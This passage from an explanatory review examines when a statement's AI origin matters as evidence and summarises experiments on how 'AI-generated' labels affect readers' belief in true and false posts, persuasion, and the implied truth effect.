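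Some researchers think machine origin matters regardless of the error rate. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argue that language models continue patterns in text without perceiving the world or forming beliefs about it. They say the same process produces true and false sentences, and that a sentence is true only when likely wording happens to match the facts or when something outside the model, such as a document search, constrains the output. They worry that readers will accept fluent answers without evaluating them. This is a reason to check AI text, and it may explain why models make certain errors. But how often a process produces errors has to be measured, and people also repeat claims they have never verified, as the pharmacist's neighbor may have done with the claim about vaccines and infertility.

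### Testimony and the genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. In his textbook *Logic* (1963), the philosopher Wesley Salmon gives the example of the Nazis, who condemned the theory of relativity because Einstein was Jewish. Einstein's background had no bearing on whether the theory was correct. A reader who dismisses the pharmacist's statement about antibiotics only because a chatbot worded it makes the same kind of mistake.

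Salmon called a person an "anti-authority" on a subject if the great majority of their statements about it are false. He argued that when such a person makes a new claim on that subject, this is good evidence against the claim. AI is far from meeting this condition in the illustrative feed, where six in seven of its posts are true, but it could meet it in a narrower setting, such as a network of accounts that uses AI to promote fake cures. Bayes' rule also allows for weaker evidence than Salmon's, since any likelihood ratio above 1 justifies some additional doubt. The fallacy is to give origin more weight than its likelihood ratio supports, or to use it to dismiss better evidence.

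Most of what people know comes from the testimony of others, and philosophers have long disagreed about why it is reasonable to believe it. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people trust witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. His reasons for doubting a witness included bad character and personal interest. Thomas Reid replied in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a listener needs independent reasons to trust testimony, while antireductionists, who follow Reid, hold that a listener may believe it unless there is a reason not to.

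For Hume, AI text would need a track record, as any other source does. Reid's default trust rests on human nature, so it is harder to extend to a chatbot. Philosophers also disagree about whether a chatbot testifies at all. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that only a speaker capable of cooperating with an audience can make an assertion, but that AI output may still pass on knowledge. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, place chatbots in an intermediate category of "proto-assertors". According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because no speaker in the exchange takes responsibility for its output.

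A reader can judge a chatbot's reliability without settling this dispute. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people already adjust their trust in AI output to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the system's past performance. A chatbot's record can justify trusting its summary of antibiotic guidelines while doubting its answers about last week's election.

### Claims that depend on who is speaking

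The case for asking about a statement's origin is much stronger when its value depends on who made it. Origin may then bear on whether the statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, or whether anyone is accountable for it.

**Eyewitness and personal testimony.** Suppose a post reads, "My daughter had a seizure an hour after her vaccination, and I was in the room." If a chatbot invented the story, nobody was in the room and the statement is false. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that models asked for a diary from their own point of view often describe a human lifestyle. She argues that whether models' reports about their own minds count as evidence depends on two conditions, reference and causation. A similar test applies to the seizure post. Its "I" must refer to a real parent, and something that parent saw must have caused the report.

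If a story about a child's seizure after a vaccine turns out to be invented, the reader should go back to what she believed before reading it, not become more confident that the vaccine is safe. A chatbot could write the story whether or not the vaccine causes seizures, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 on that question. AI wording doesn't show that the story is invented, because a real parent might have asked a chatbot to translate her account.

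**Impersonation.** When a post claims to come from a particular person, its origin is part of what it claims. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that the most common AI content about politics in the Full Fact articles was video, with or without audio, that seemed to show prominent figures announcing policies that did not exist. Proof that a minister never spoke the words shows that "the minister announced this" is false. For a written statement, the test is whether the minister authorized it, since a minister can approve a text that a chatbot drafted. A signed content credential can help to establish that authorization.

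Some AI characters pose as members of a profession without impersonating a particular person. Science Feedback describes a YouTube video in which an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro", with a white coat and fake diplomas, claims that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had about 61,700 views and no AI label. Learning that she doesn't exist removes the medical authority behind the claim and shows that no doctor is accountable for it, but doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Some studies have explored the effect in rats, but no solid evidence supports it in humans.

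**A faked consensus.** Many people saying the same thing is better evidence than one person saying it, provided they reached their views independently. If each independent report doubled the odds that a claim is true, ten reports would multiply the odds by 1,024. If one operator wrote all ten, together they would only double the odds. The operator would also be deceiving readers by posing as ten people. AI makes this deception easier, but someone could type the ten posts by hand. Ten patients who use a chatbot to describe their own side effects are still ten witnesses. If they all asked the same chatbot what the side effects were, their posts would share a source even though nobody meant to deceive. Origin matters here because it affects the number of independent sources, which a label on each post does not show.

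**Invented citations.** Chatbots sometimes cite works that don't exist. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026), an article about the health study above, describes polished answers with footnotes that "lead nowhere". A statement that a study found something is false if the study doesn't exist, so AI origin is a reason to look up the reference. Once the reader has checked whether the source exists and supports the claim, the text's origin adds no further evidence about the citation. The medical claim may still be true if the citation is invented, but the citation is no evidence for it.

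**Images offered as proof.** A photograph or video is evidence of an event because a camera had to be there to record it. An AI-generated one could look the same whether or not the event happened. EDMO lists a case in which an AI-generated image appeared to show a Danish school class taking part in a Muslim prayer. Because the image was AI-generated, it was no proof that such a prayer took place.

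Most misleading pictures, however, are real. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, analyzed about 150,000 posts on X whose images or videos Community Notes contributors had described as misleading. AI had generated 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos. Authentic material in a false context, such as an old photograph presented as new, made up 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos. Those posts would correctly have no AI label, but a fuller provenance record, with the time and place of the recording, could expose the false caption.

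A reader may want to know who is accountable for a statement, either to ask for a correction or to know whom to blame if advice about medicines causes harm. This is reasonable even when the advice is right, and a named author who risks her reputation also has a reason to get the facts right. But an AI label is a poor guide to accountability. A pharmacist who signed a chatbot's draft can answer a patient's questions about it, while it may be impossible to find the person who wrote an anonymous post without AI.

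## Do AI labels make people doubt true statements?

An AI label on the pharmacist's post adds no information about antibiotics, but it may make some patients believe the post less. Researchers test this by showing groups of people the same text with different labels, or with none, and asking how accurate it is. Since only the label varies, a difference between the groups' ratings shows its effect. In most experiments, AI labels slightly lowered belief in true statements. Two experiments found no clear effect, and in another the labels also raised belief in false statements.

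### News headlines

The earliest large experiments predate ChatGPT. In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) showed 4,034 Americans real headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false according to the fact-checking site Snopes. A tag credited each headline to a human reporter or to an "AI reporter", described to participants as an algorithm that works with little or no human intervention. Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

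In the first experiment, 3,029 people each saw only one kind of tag. Those who saw the AI tag rated the headlines 0.076 points lower on average. The drop was 0.068 points for true headlines and 0.085 for false ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second experiment, 1,005 people saw both kinds of tag side by side, and the drop was larger, at 0.145 points. It was almost the same for true headlines (0.140) and false ones (0.143).

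The paper reports these drops as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, which makes them sound larger than they are. On the scale from 1 to 4, the drops were 0.076 and 0.145 points, or 2.5% and 4.8% of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. The drop in the first experiment is about what would result if 8 in 100 readers had chosen the next lower answer and the rest had answered as before.

Longoni and colleagues had no group that saw headlines without a tag, so they couldn't tell whether the AI tag lowered belief or the human tag raised it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, compared labeled headlines with unlabeled ones in two experiments with 4,976 participants. They ran the first in the United States from August 31 to September 4, 2023. Each of 1,976 people saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them true and half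 false. Half were the original headlines, and ChatGPT had written the other half from the articles' text. One group saw no labels, and another saw a "false" label on the false headlines. The other groups saw an AI label on all of ChatGPT's headlines, on some of them, or on a mixture of AI and human headlines. Half of the participants rated each headline's accuracy on a six-point scale, and the other half rated how likely they were to share it.

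The AI label lowered the accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points. The estimated effect on sharing was smaller and not statistically significant, perhaps because most people didn't want to share any of the headlines. When headlines written by people were wrongly labeled as AI, their combined ratings for accuracy and sharing also fell, by 0.12 to 0.20 points depending on the comparison. All these effects were similar for true and false headlines.

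Altay and Gilardi put the effect of the AI label at 2.66 percentage points and that of the "false" label at 9.33. Participants evidently did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they still rated true headlines as less accurate when they carried that label. The group without labels had rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label removed roughly all of that advantage.

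The second experiment, in March 2024, had about 3,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who each rated ten headlines. This time the label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.12 points.

A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines by the same amount makes readers more suspicious but no better at telling true from false, as with the general warning in the earlier example.

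### A full article and a national sample

Both teams recruited participants from online services whose members volunteer to take surveys, and volunteers may react differently from other people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a probability sample instead. The survey company draws addresses at random, so each member of the target population has a known chance of selection. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everyone a regular sum, on a page that looked like the BBC's news site. For about half, the article ended with an icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

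The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy and concern about misinformation in online news hardly changed; support fell by 0.022 points on a five-point scale, well within chance. The accuracy result did not depend on whether the article argued for basic income or presented both sides.

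Before reading the article, half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and how news organizations use it. Wang and colleagues expected the explanation to increase the label's negative effect, but it reduced the effect by 0.160 points. Given the average drop of 0.163, this implies a drop of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. In the half of participants who answered a question about generative AI, 53% had heard little or nothing about it or weren't sure. The researchers suggest that some of the drop came from unfamiliarity. If so, it may have shrunk since 2024 as more people have used chatbots.

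This experiment is the best evidence that the drop in perceived accuracy extends beyond survey volunteers. But it used only one topic, and its label mentioned ChatGPT. It also included no false version of the article, so it can't show whether the label affected readers' ability to tell true from false.

### Labels that raised belief in false posts

Lin and Zhang (2026) report a very different result in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. Between March and May 2024, they showed 433 participants in China eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote all the posts from articles on an official website that debunks science rumors. Four posts were accurate and four repeated the rumors. Half were about food safety and half about preventing heart and eye disease. For each post, the survey software randomly decided whether to add a red notice at the top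 saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some of the posts were wrong, and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5.

Lin and Zhang had expected the notice to lower belief in the false posts and raise belief in the true ones. It did the opposite in both cases. The paper doesn't give average ratings for the four kinds of post, but its regression table shows how far each lay from the labeled true posts:

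| | Without the notice | With the notice | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.209 | 0 (baseline) | −0.209 |
| False posts | −0.626 | +0.087 | +0.713 |

The figure for unlabeled false posts is the sum of three coefficients, which are 0.209, 0.087 and −0.922. The paper cites the last as evidence that the notice raised belief in false posts, but the rise itself was 0.713. The coefficient of −0.922 reflects the difference between that rise and the 0.209 drop in belief in true posts. A separate analysis in the paper supports this reading. Among people with average attitudes toward AI, the notice lowered belief in true posts by 0.312 points on food and 0.104 on disease, an average of 0.208.

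Without the notice, participants rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they rated false posts slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, so on average they did not distinguish true posts from false ones. If this held generally, AI labels would make people worse at recognizing misinformation.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The result for false posts comes from only four posts, and mostly from the two about food. The notice raised the ratings of false food posts by about 1.05 points for people with average attitudes toward AI. For the overall rise to be 0.71, the rise for false disease posts must have been only about 0.37. With so few posts, an oddity in one could account for much of the effect. Lin and Zhang found no significant differences between posts, but they acknowledge that their test had little power with only eight posts.

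They also chose false posts that few people would believe. In a pretest with 50 people, they kept a false post only if its average credibility was between 1.5 and 2.5, and a true post only if it scored above 3.5. This selection can't have produced the rise by itself, because the same posts appeared with and without the notice. But ratings near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise than to fall. The experiment also left out convincing falsehoods, which are more dangerous, and readers might react differently to a notice on those.

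More than half of the participants were between 21 and 30, and all the data come from one country. Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese optimism about technology explains the contrast with Western results, but they didn't compare countries. In the American experiments, which used more headlines, AI labels lowered belief in both true and false items. The rise for false posts needs to be replicated with many more posts, including plausible false ones, before anyone bases policy on it. The drop for true posts is less surprising because other teams found similar results.

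### A label that most readers missed

König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, found that an AI label had no clear effect on readers in Germany. In September 2024 they had ChatGPT write short texts about diets, supplements and snacks, and a nutritional scientist on the team confirmed that the texts were correct. Each of 774 adults then read one text. For about half of them, a note below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Readers who saw the note rated the text's trustworthiness at 5.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.38 among those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). The note also made no significant difference to how interesting or understandable people found the text, or to whether they intended to follow the advice or share it.

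These figures are consistent with either no effect of the note or a small drop in trustworthiness like the one other teams found. The difference in trustworthiness was 0.14 standard deviations, about the same as in Longoni and colleagues' second experiment, but König and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect effects of 0.2 or more. When they added back 54 people who had said that their data should not be used, the difference became statistically significant (p = 0.030), although it was hardly any larger.

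It also shows that readers often overlook a label. Of the 383 people whose text carried the note, 159 (41.5%) said that the text named its author, and only 135 (35%) correctly identified the author as ChatGPT or an AI. People with more education or more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to answer correctly. Readers who noticed the note were less willing to share the text than those who missed it (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7), but did not find the text significantly less trustworthy. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the note may not have caused the difference in willingness to share.

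König and colleagues asked all participants to draft a WhatsApp message telling a friend about the text, and only 17 of the 569 people who did so mentioned AI. Roughly half of the 569 had never seen the note, but most of those who had seen it still left it out. A patient who tells a friend about the pharmacist's labeled post will probably pass on what it says about antibiotics without mentioning the chatbot.

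A more prominent disclosure may have more effect. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages, including one about antibiotic use. When readers learned at the start that AI had generated the messages, they found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information. When they learned it only afterwards, they lost trust in the organization behind the messages. So the pharmacist also risks losing her patients' trust if she leaves the label off and they later find out about the chatbot.

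### Do labels make AI text less persuasive?

People can rate a text as less accurate and still be swayed by its argument, so Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured changes in opinion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. On July 1 and 2, 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy position from 0 to 100, read a short message in favor of it and rated their support again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. One message argued that colleges should pay student athletes and another that geoengineering is too risky, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*. Participants saw a label crediting the message to an expert AI model, one crediting it to a human policy expert, or no label.

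The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved only 0.11 points more than people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, but this difference was not significant either. The groups also did not differ significantly in how accurate they rated the messages or how willing they were to share them.

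Inattention can't explain this result, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who disbelieved the label they saw, the AI label's disadvantage relative to the human label grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. The researchers found no such difference by party, education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI.

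Several features of the experiment may have weakened the label's effect. The label called the model an expert, which TikTok's and YouTube's labels do not. The messages relied on evidence and logic, and the researchers suggest that readers may accept such arguments whoever makes them. Even without a label, 31% of participants thought that AI had written the message, and about 30% weren't sure.

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, because their label lowered the article's perceived accuracy without reducing support for basic income. Other results are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI than when it credited them to a human, especially a human expert. In another experiment it describes, the label made little difference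 when messages were tailored to the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because researchers measured different things, since how persuasive people find an argument doesn't necessarily predict whether it changes their minds.

These findings are discouraging for lawmakers who hope that labels will reduce the effect of AI propaganda. But they are not a direct test, because Gallegos and colleagues used messages whose factual errors had been corrected, on topics about which few people had firm views.

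### Why would a label lower belief?

Many researchers attribute the drop to algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm's output less than a person's, particularly on matters of judgment or after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in Longoni and colleagues' first experiment trusted AI reporters less than human ones, with averages of 2.57 and 3.30 on a five-point scale. That gap is 18% of the scale's range, but the AI tag lowered the headlines' ratings by only 2.5%. People apparently judged specific headlines mostly by what they said. Lower trust was statistically associated with lower accuracy ratings, but the researchers did not vary trust independently, so they draw no strong causal conclusion.

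The drop may instead reflect a preference for text written by people. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) describes a study by Zhang and Gosline in which participants rated content more highly when they believed a human expert had produced it, while knowing about AI involvement made little difference. This preference could explain part of the gap in Longoni and colleagues' experiments, where every headline was labeled as written by either AI or a human. Altay and Gilardi, as well as Wang and colleagues, also found a drop compared with unlabeled text, which the preference could fully explain only if readers assumed that a person had written the unlabeled text.

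Altay and Gilardi suggest a more specific explanation, that readers assume AI wrote the text without human supervision. In the second experiment, the label had no significant effect on readers who learned that AI had only polished or drafted the text. If they are right, people object more to the lack of a human check than to the use of AI. A reader who sees "AI-generated" on the pharmacist's post would wrongly conclude that no pharmacist had read it.

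Another common belief, that machines are more objective and accurate than people, should raise ratings. Psychologists call this the "machine heuristic", and readers seem to hold it to some extent. In one of the experiments on disclaimers reported in *Always Check Important Information!*, participants attributed such qualities to AI authors more than to human ones. Longoni and colleagues had considered that this belief might make AI news more credible, but they found the opposite.

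Lin and Zhang use the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective, to explain why their notice raised belief in false posts. But the notice was the same on every post, so the heuristic should have raised belief in true posts too. To explain why belief in true posts fell, Lin and Zhang add that people see AI as competent but cold and therefore think less of its explanations. A simpler possibility is that readers judged the notice instead of the text and gave all labeled posts similar ratings, which would lower belief in true posts and raise it in false ones. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

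### How large and how consistent is the effect?

The experiments used different scales, so the table below shows each change as a fraction of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. It includes only ratings of accuracy, credibility or trustworthiness, not sharing.

| Experiment | Participants | AI label compared with | Change in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
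| Longoni and colleagues, first | 3,029, US | Human tag | −0.076 (scale 1–4) | −2.5% |
| Longoni and colleagues, second | 1,005, US | Human tag | −0.145 (1–4) | −4.8% |
| Altay and Gilardi, first | 1,976, US | No label | −0.21 (1–6) | −4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, second | About 3,000, US and UK | No label | −0.12 (1–6) | −2.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861, Britain | No label | −0.163 (1–5) | −4.1% |
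| Lin and Zhang, true posts | 433, China | No label | −0.209 (1–5) | −5.2% |
| Lin and Zhang, false posts | 433, China | No label | +0.713 (1–5) | +17.8% |
| König and colleagues | 774, Germany | No label | −0.17 (1–7), not significant | −2.8% |

Apart from the false posts in China, the estimates are drops of between 2% and 5% of the scale, and the nonsignificant German result also falls within that range. The drops are much more similar than the papers' headlines suggest. The main exception is Gallegos and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy ratings. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) describes the effects of disclosure on trustworthiness and credibility in earlier research as mostly negative.

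The drop is small compared with the effect of the content itself. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, unlabeled true headlines scored 1.32 points higher than false ones, about six times the 0.21-point drop caused by an AI label. Few readers will go from belief to disbelief because of a label alone.

A small drop in belief can still cause more errors when most posts are true. Take the hypothetical reader from the earlier example, who believes 80% of true posts and 40% of false ones. Suppose an AI label makes every post seem less believable by 0.14 standard deviations, as in Longoni and colleagues' second experiment. She would then believe about 76% of true posts and 35% of false ones. On a feed of 90 true and 10 false posts, all labeled, her errors would rise from 22 to about 25, because she would doubt almost four more true posts and believe only about 0.5 fewer false ones. Pfänder and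 Altay found in their pooled data that readers already err toward doubt, and the label adds to that doubt.

Only three of the six teams tested both true and false statements, so there is less evidence about discernment than about belief. In the two American studies that tested both, the label lowered belief in true and false statements by similar amounts. No experiment in the table found that an AI label made readers clearly better at telling true from false.

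Most of the data come from 2024 or earlier, and the effect may change as AI becomes more familiar. Longoni and colleagues thought that disclosure might even increase trust if the public came to see AI as the default author. Altay and Gilardi expect the drop to shrink if people get used to AI writing, but to grow if AI mostly spreads misleading content or if news coverage gives people that impression.

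## What do AI labels do to unlabeled posts, and does better wording help?

Even a perfect system of AI labels would not label the false post by the pharmacist's neighbor. Readers who are used to seeing labels may take a missing one as a sign that a post can be trusted, in which case labeling AI posts would make the neighbor's false claim more believable.

### The implied truth effect

Researchers first found this side effect in warnings from fact-checkers. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 24 headlines, half true and half false, to 5,271 Americans in the style of Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the 12 false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a notice Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The warning lowered belief in those six, but this group also rated the headlines without a warning,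 both true and false, as more accurate than the first group did. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect.

Both changes were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered ratings by 0.032 and its absence raised them by 0.011, according to *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), a later study of AI labels. But fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of what people post, so many more false headlines go without a warning than get one. If both effects stayed the same size regardless of how many headlines had warnings, putting warnings on fewer than about a quarter of false headlines would increase total belief in false headlines. The effects may not stay the same, because readers who rarely see a warning have less reason to infer anything from its absence.

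A perfectly rational reader would also believe unmarked headlines more. Suppose she gives a headline a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines and never make mistakes. A true headline would then never carry a warning, and a false one would escape with a probability of 60%. The chance that an unmarked headline is true is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

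If she thinks fact-checkers examine 80% of headlines, the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises to 83%. The effect disappears if fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they examine. An unmarked headline is then one that nobody has examined, so its chance of being true goes back to 50%.

Pennycook and colleagues tested this remedy in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When only some false headlines carried a "FALSE" tag, people were more willing to share the untagged ones. Adding "TRUE" tags to some of the true headlines eliminated and slightly reversed this effect. Many participants who saw only "FALSE" tags said they thought someone had verified the untagged headlines, but far fewer thought so when there were also "TRUE" tags. Mitrevska and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, write that the implied truth effect persists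 even after researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

A missing AI label should change a reader's belief much less than a missing fact-check warning. In the earlier illustrative feed with moderate AI use, 100 of 1,000 posts, or 10%, are false. If fact-checkers put a warning on half of the false posts, 50 of the 950 unmarked posts are false, or 5.3%. If the platform instead labels half of the AI-written posts, 70 of the 790 unmarked posts are false, or 8.9%. A reader who understood AI labels would therefore trust unlabeled posts only slightly more than before. Experiments can test whether real readers react this way.

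### An experiment with true and false claims

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran the most complete test, using images. They showed 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a caption, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. For each post, participants said whether they believed its claim and how confident they were.

The researchers used six posts for each combination of image (human-made or AI-generated) and claim (true or false). One human-made photograph accompanied a true claim about an attempt to save ballots from arson, and another accompanied a false claim about an unknown species in Chernobyl. One AI-generated image accompanied a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the series *Wednesday*, and another accompanied a false claim that a mob of migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham.

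A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images. For a third group, the label was wrongly missing from four of the AI images and wrongly added to four of the human-made ones. The researchers told the second and third groups that the platform labels images that might be AI-generated.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues had three rival hypotheses. Labels might remind people to think about whether posts are true, which would improve their judgment of every post. They might make people examine only the labeled posts more carefully. Or people might simply rely on the label, taking it to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true". Each hypothesis predicts a different change in the number of correct answers compared with the control group:

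| | AI image, true claim | AI image, false claim | Human-made image, true claim | Human-made image, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People examine all posts more carefully | More correct | More correct | More correct | More correct |
| People examine labeled posts more carefully | More correct | More correct | No change | No change |
| People rely on the label | Fewer correct | More correct | More correct | Fewer correct |
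| Result | Fewer correct | More correct | No clear change | Fewer correct |

In three of the four columns, the results fit the hypothesis that participants relied on the label. They contradict both other hypotheses. The labels helped participants reject false claims with AI images, as lawmakers want. Participants had an 84.9% chance of correctly rejecting such a claim when the image was labeled and an 82.1% chance when it was not. But labeling also made them less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that correct answers fell by roughly five percentage points in the first case and three in the second.

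On balance, the labels therefore made participants slightly worse at telling true from false in this set of posts. Sensitivity (d′), which measures this ability, was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two groups with labels, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Given how strongly participants leaned toward "false" overall, a d′ of 0.47 corresponds to believing about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and a d′ of 0.41 to about 40% and 25%.

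The third group's answers also suggest that people relied on the label. These participants rejected fewer false claims with AI images, and believed more true ones, than the group whose labels were all correct, as one would expect if they treated unlabeled AI images as human-made. The wrong labels on human-made images had no significant effect, but each participant saw only four of them. Participants were also poor at noticing labeling errors. In the group with perfect labels, 67% said they had seen unlabeled AI images, although there were none. About three-quarters of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

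Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the increased belief in false claims with human-made images. One is an implied truth effect, in which people assume that the platform labels everything that is false. The other is distraction, in which people watch for AI and pay less attention to older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. An implied truth effect should also have raised belief in true claims with human-made images, but the researchers found no such rise (p = 0.74). Distraction fits that result somewhat better, though the experiment tested neither explanation directly.

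The experiment was artificial in some ways. The researchers could not find enough AI images with true claims on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. They also asked participants to look for false claims, which people scrolling through a feed may not do. Finally, they used equal numbers of AI and human-made images, whereas Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI had generated only about 16% of the images that Community Notes contributors on X described as misleading. If the labels had the same effects on 100 false posts with that mix, readers would believe about two more of them than they would without labels.

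### Why did headlines show no such effect?

For text, Altay and Gilardi tested for the same side effect in both of their experiments and found no significant change in ratings of unlabeled headlines. In the second, unlabeled headlines scored 0.04 points higher on a six-point scale when other headlines carried AI labels (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11, p = 0.34). This is the best available evidence that AI labels on text don't change how people rate unlabeled text.

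This result does not rule out a small effect. The estimate is 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.022, which includes the 0.011 that Pennycook and colleagues found for fact-check warnings. The design of the second experiment could also have hidden an effect. Altay and Gilardi told all participants that any AI-generated headline would carry a label, so the control group, which saw no labels, had the same reason as everyone else to think that the unlabeled headlines were human-written. Participants in the first experiment got no such notice, but its "false" labels had no significant effect on unlabeled headlines either.

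Pawelczyk and colleagues, who also studied images, did find a small effect on unlabeled posts. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half with AI images and half with authentic news photographs, and asked whether the events shown had happened. Two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images. The label lowered belief in the labeled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and belief in unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

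Some of that rise was an improvement, because belief in the authentic photographs, which showed real events, rose by 0.024. Belief in the unlabeled AI images rose by a nonsignificant 0.011, though the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The experiment did not include authentic photographs with false captions, the posts for which Höltervennhoff and colleagues found harm.

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The estimates for unlabeled content are 0.008 for headlines and 0.019 for images, and the margins of error overlap. An effect of this size would rarely change anyone's mind about a single post. It could still matter on a large platform, because most false posts will carry no AI label. People write many of them without AI, and platforms fail to label many of the rest. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that Rijsbosch and colleagues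 uploaded AI content with standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and only 61% of it received a label. The platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified on them.

### Describing the process or the harm

If readers take "AI-generated" as a judgment about whether a post is true, different wording might help. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn of harm. They ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading.

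In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, a "False" label by 0.23 and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. The difference between the "AI-Generated" and "False" labels could be due to chance. The "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. Wittenberg and colleagues note that this may be desirable if the label is only meant to inform, but not if platforms want it to slow the spread of misinformation.

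Their participants also drew conclusions about truth from labels that only described origin. In the second experiment, participants rated the AI label as more helpful than a label saying the image could mislead them, even for judging whether the content was true. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI label as less helpful for this than the "False" label, so the result may depend on how definite the other label's wording is.

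Pawelczyk and colleagues found that warning people that media might mislead them worked no better than labeling it as AI-generated. One group saw a label headed "AI-generated", which lowered belief by 0.091. Another saw a label headed "Misleading", whose text said that the media was AI-generated and might mislead, and this lowered belief by 0.093. The researchers suspect that people treat either label as a general signal to be careful and don't process the wording. For headlines, however, Altay and Gilardi's "false" label had a much larger effect than their AI label.

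Rewording a label about a text's origin seems to make little difference. Altay and Gilardi changed "Article generated by Artificial Intelligence" to "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" between their experiments, and note that Longoni and colleagues' "AI reporter" tag had effects of similar size.

A veracity label such as "False" or "Misleading" adds information about truth, so someone has to check the claim before the platform can attach the label. Wittenberg and colleagues could use these labels because fact-checkers had already examined every image. For the same reason, their experiments can't show what an AI label does to true posts.

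### Saying how much AI did

Another proposal is to keep labeling a text's origin but describe it more precisely. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi tested this by giving three groups different definitions of "AI-generated" before showing them any headlines. In the weak version, a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style. In the medium version, a journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strong version, AI chose the topic and wrote everything. Participants then answered a question about the definition, and the researchers repeated the definition to make sure they had understood it.

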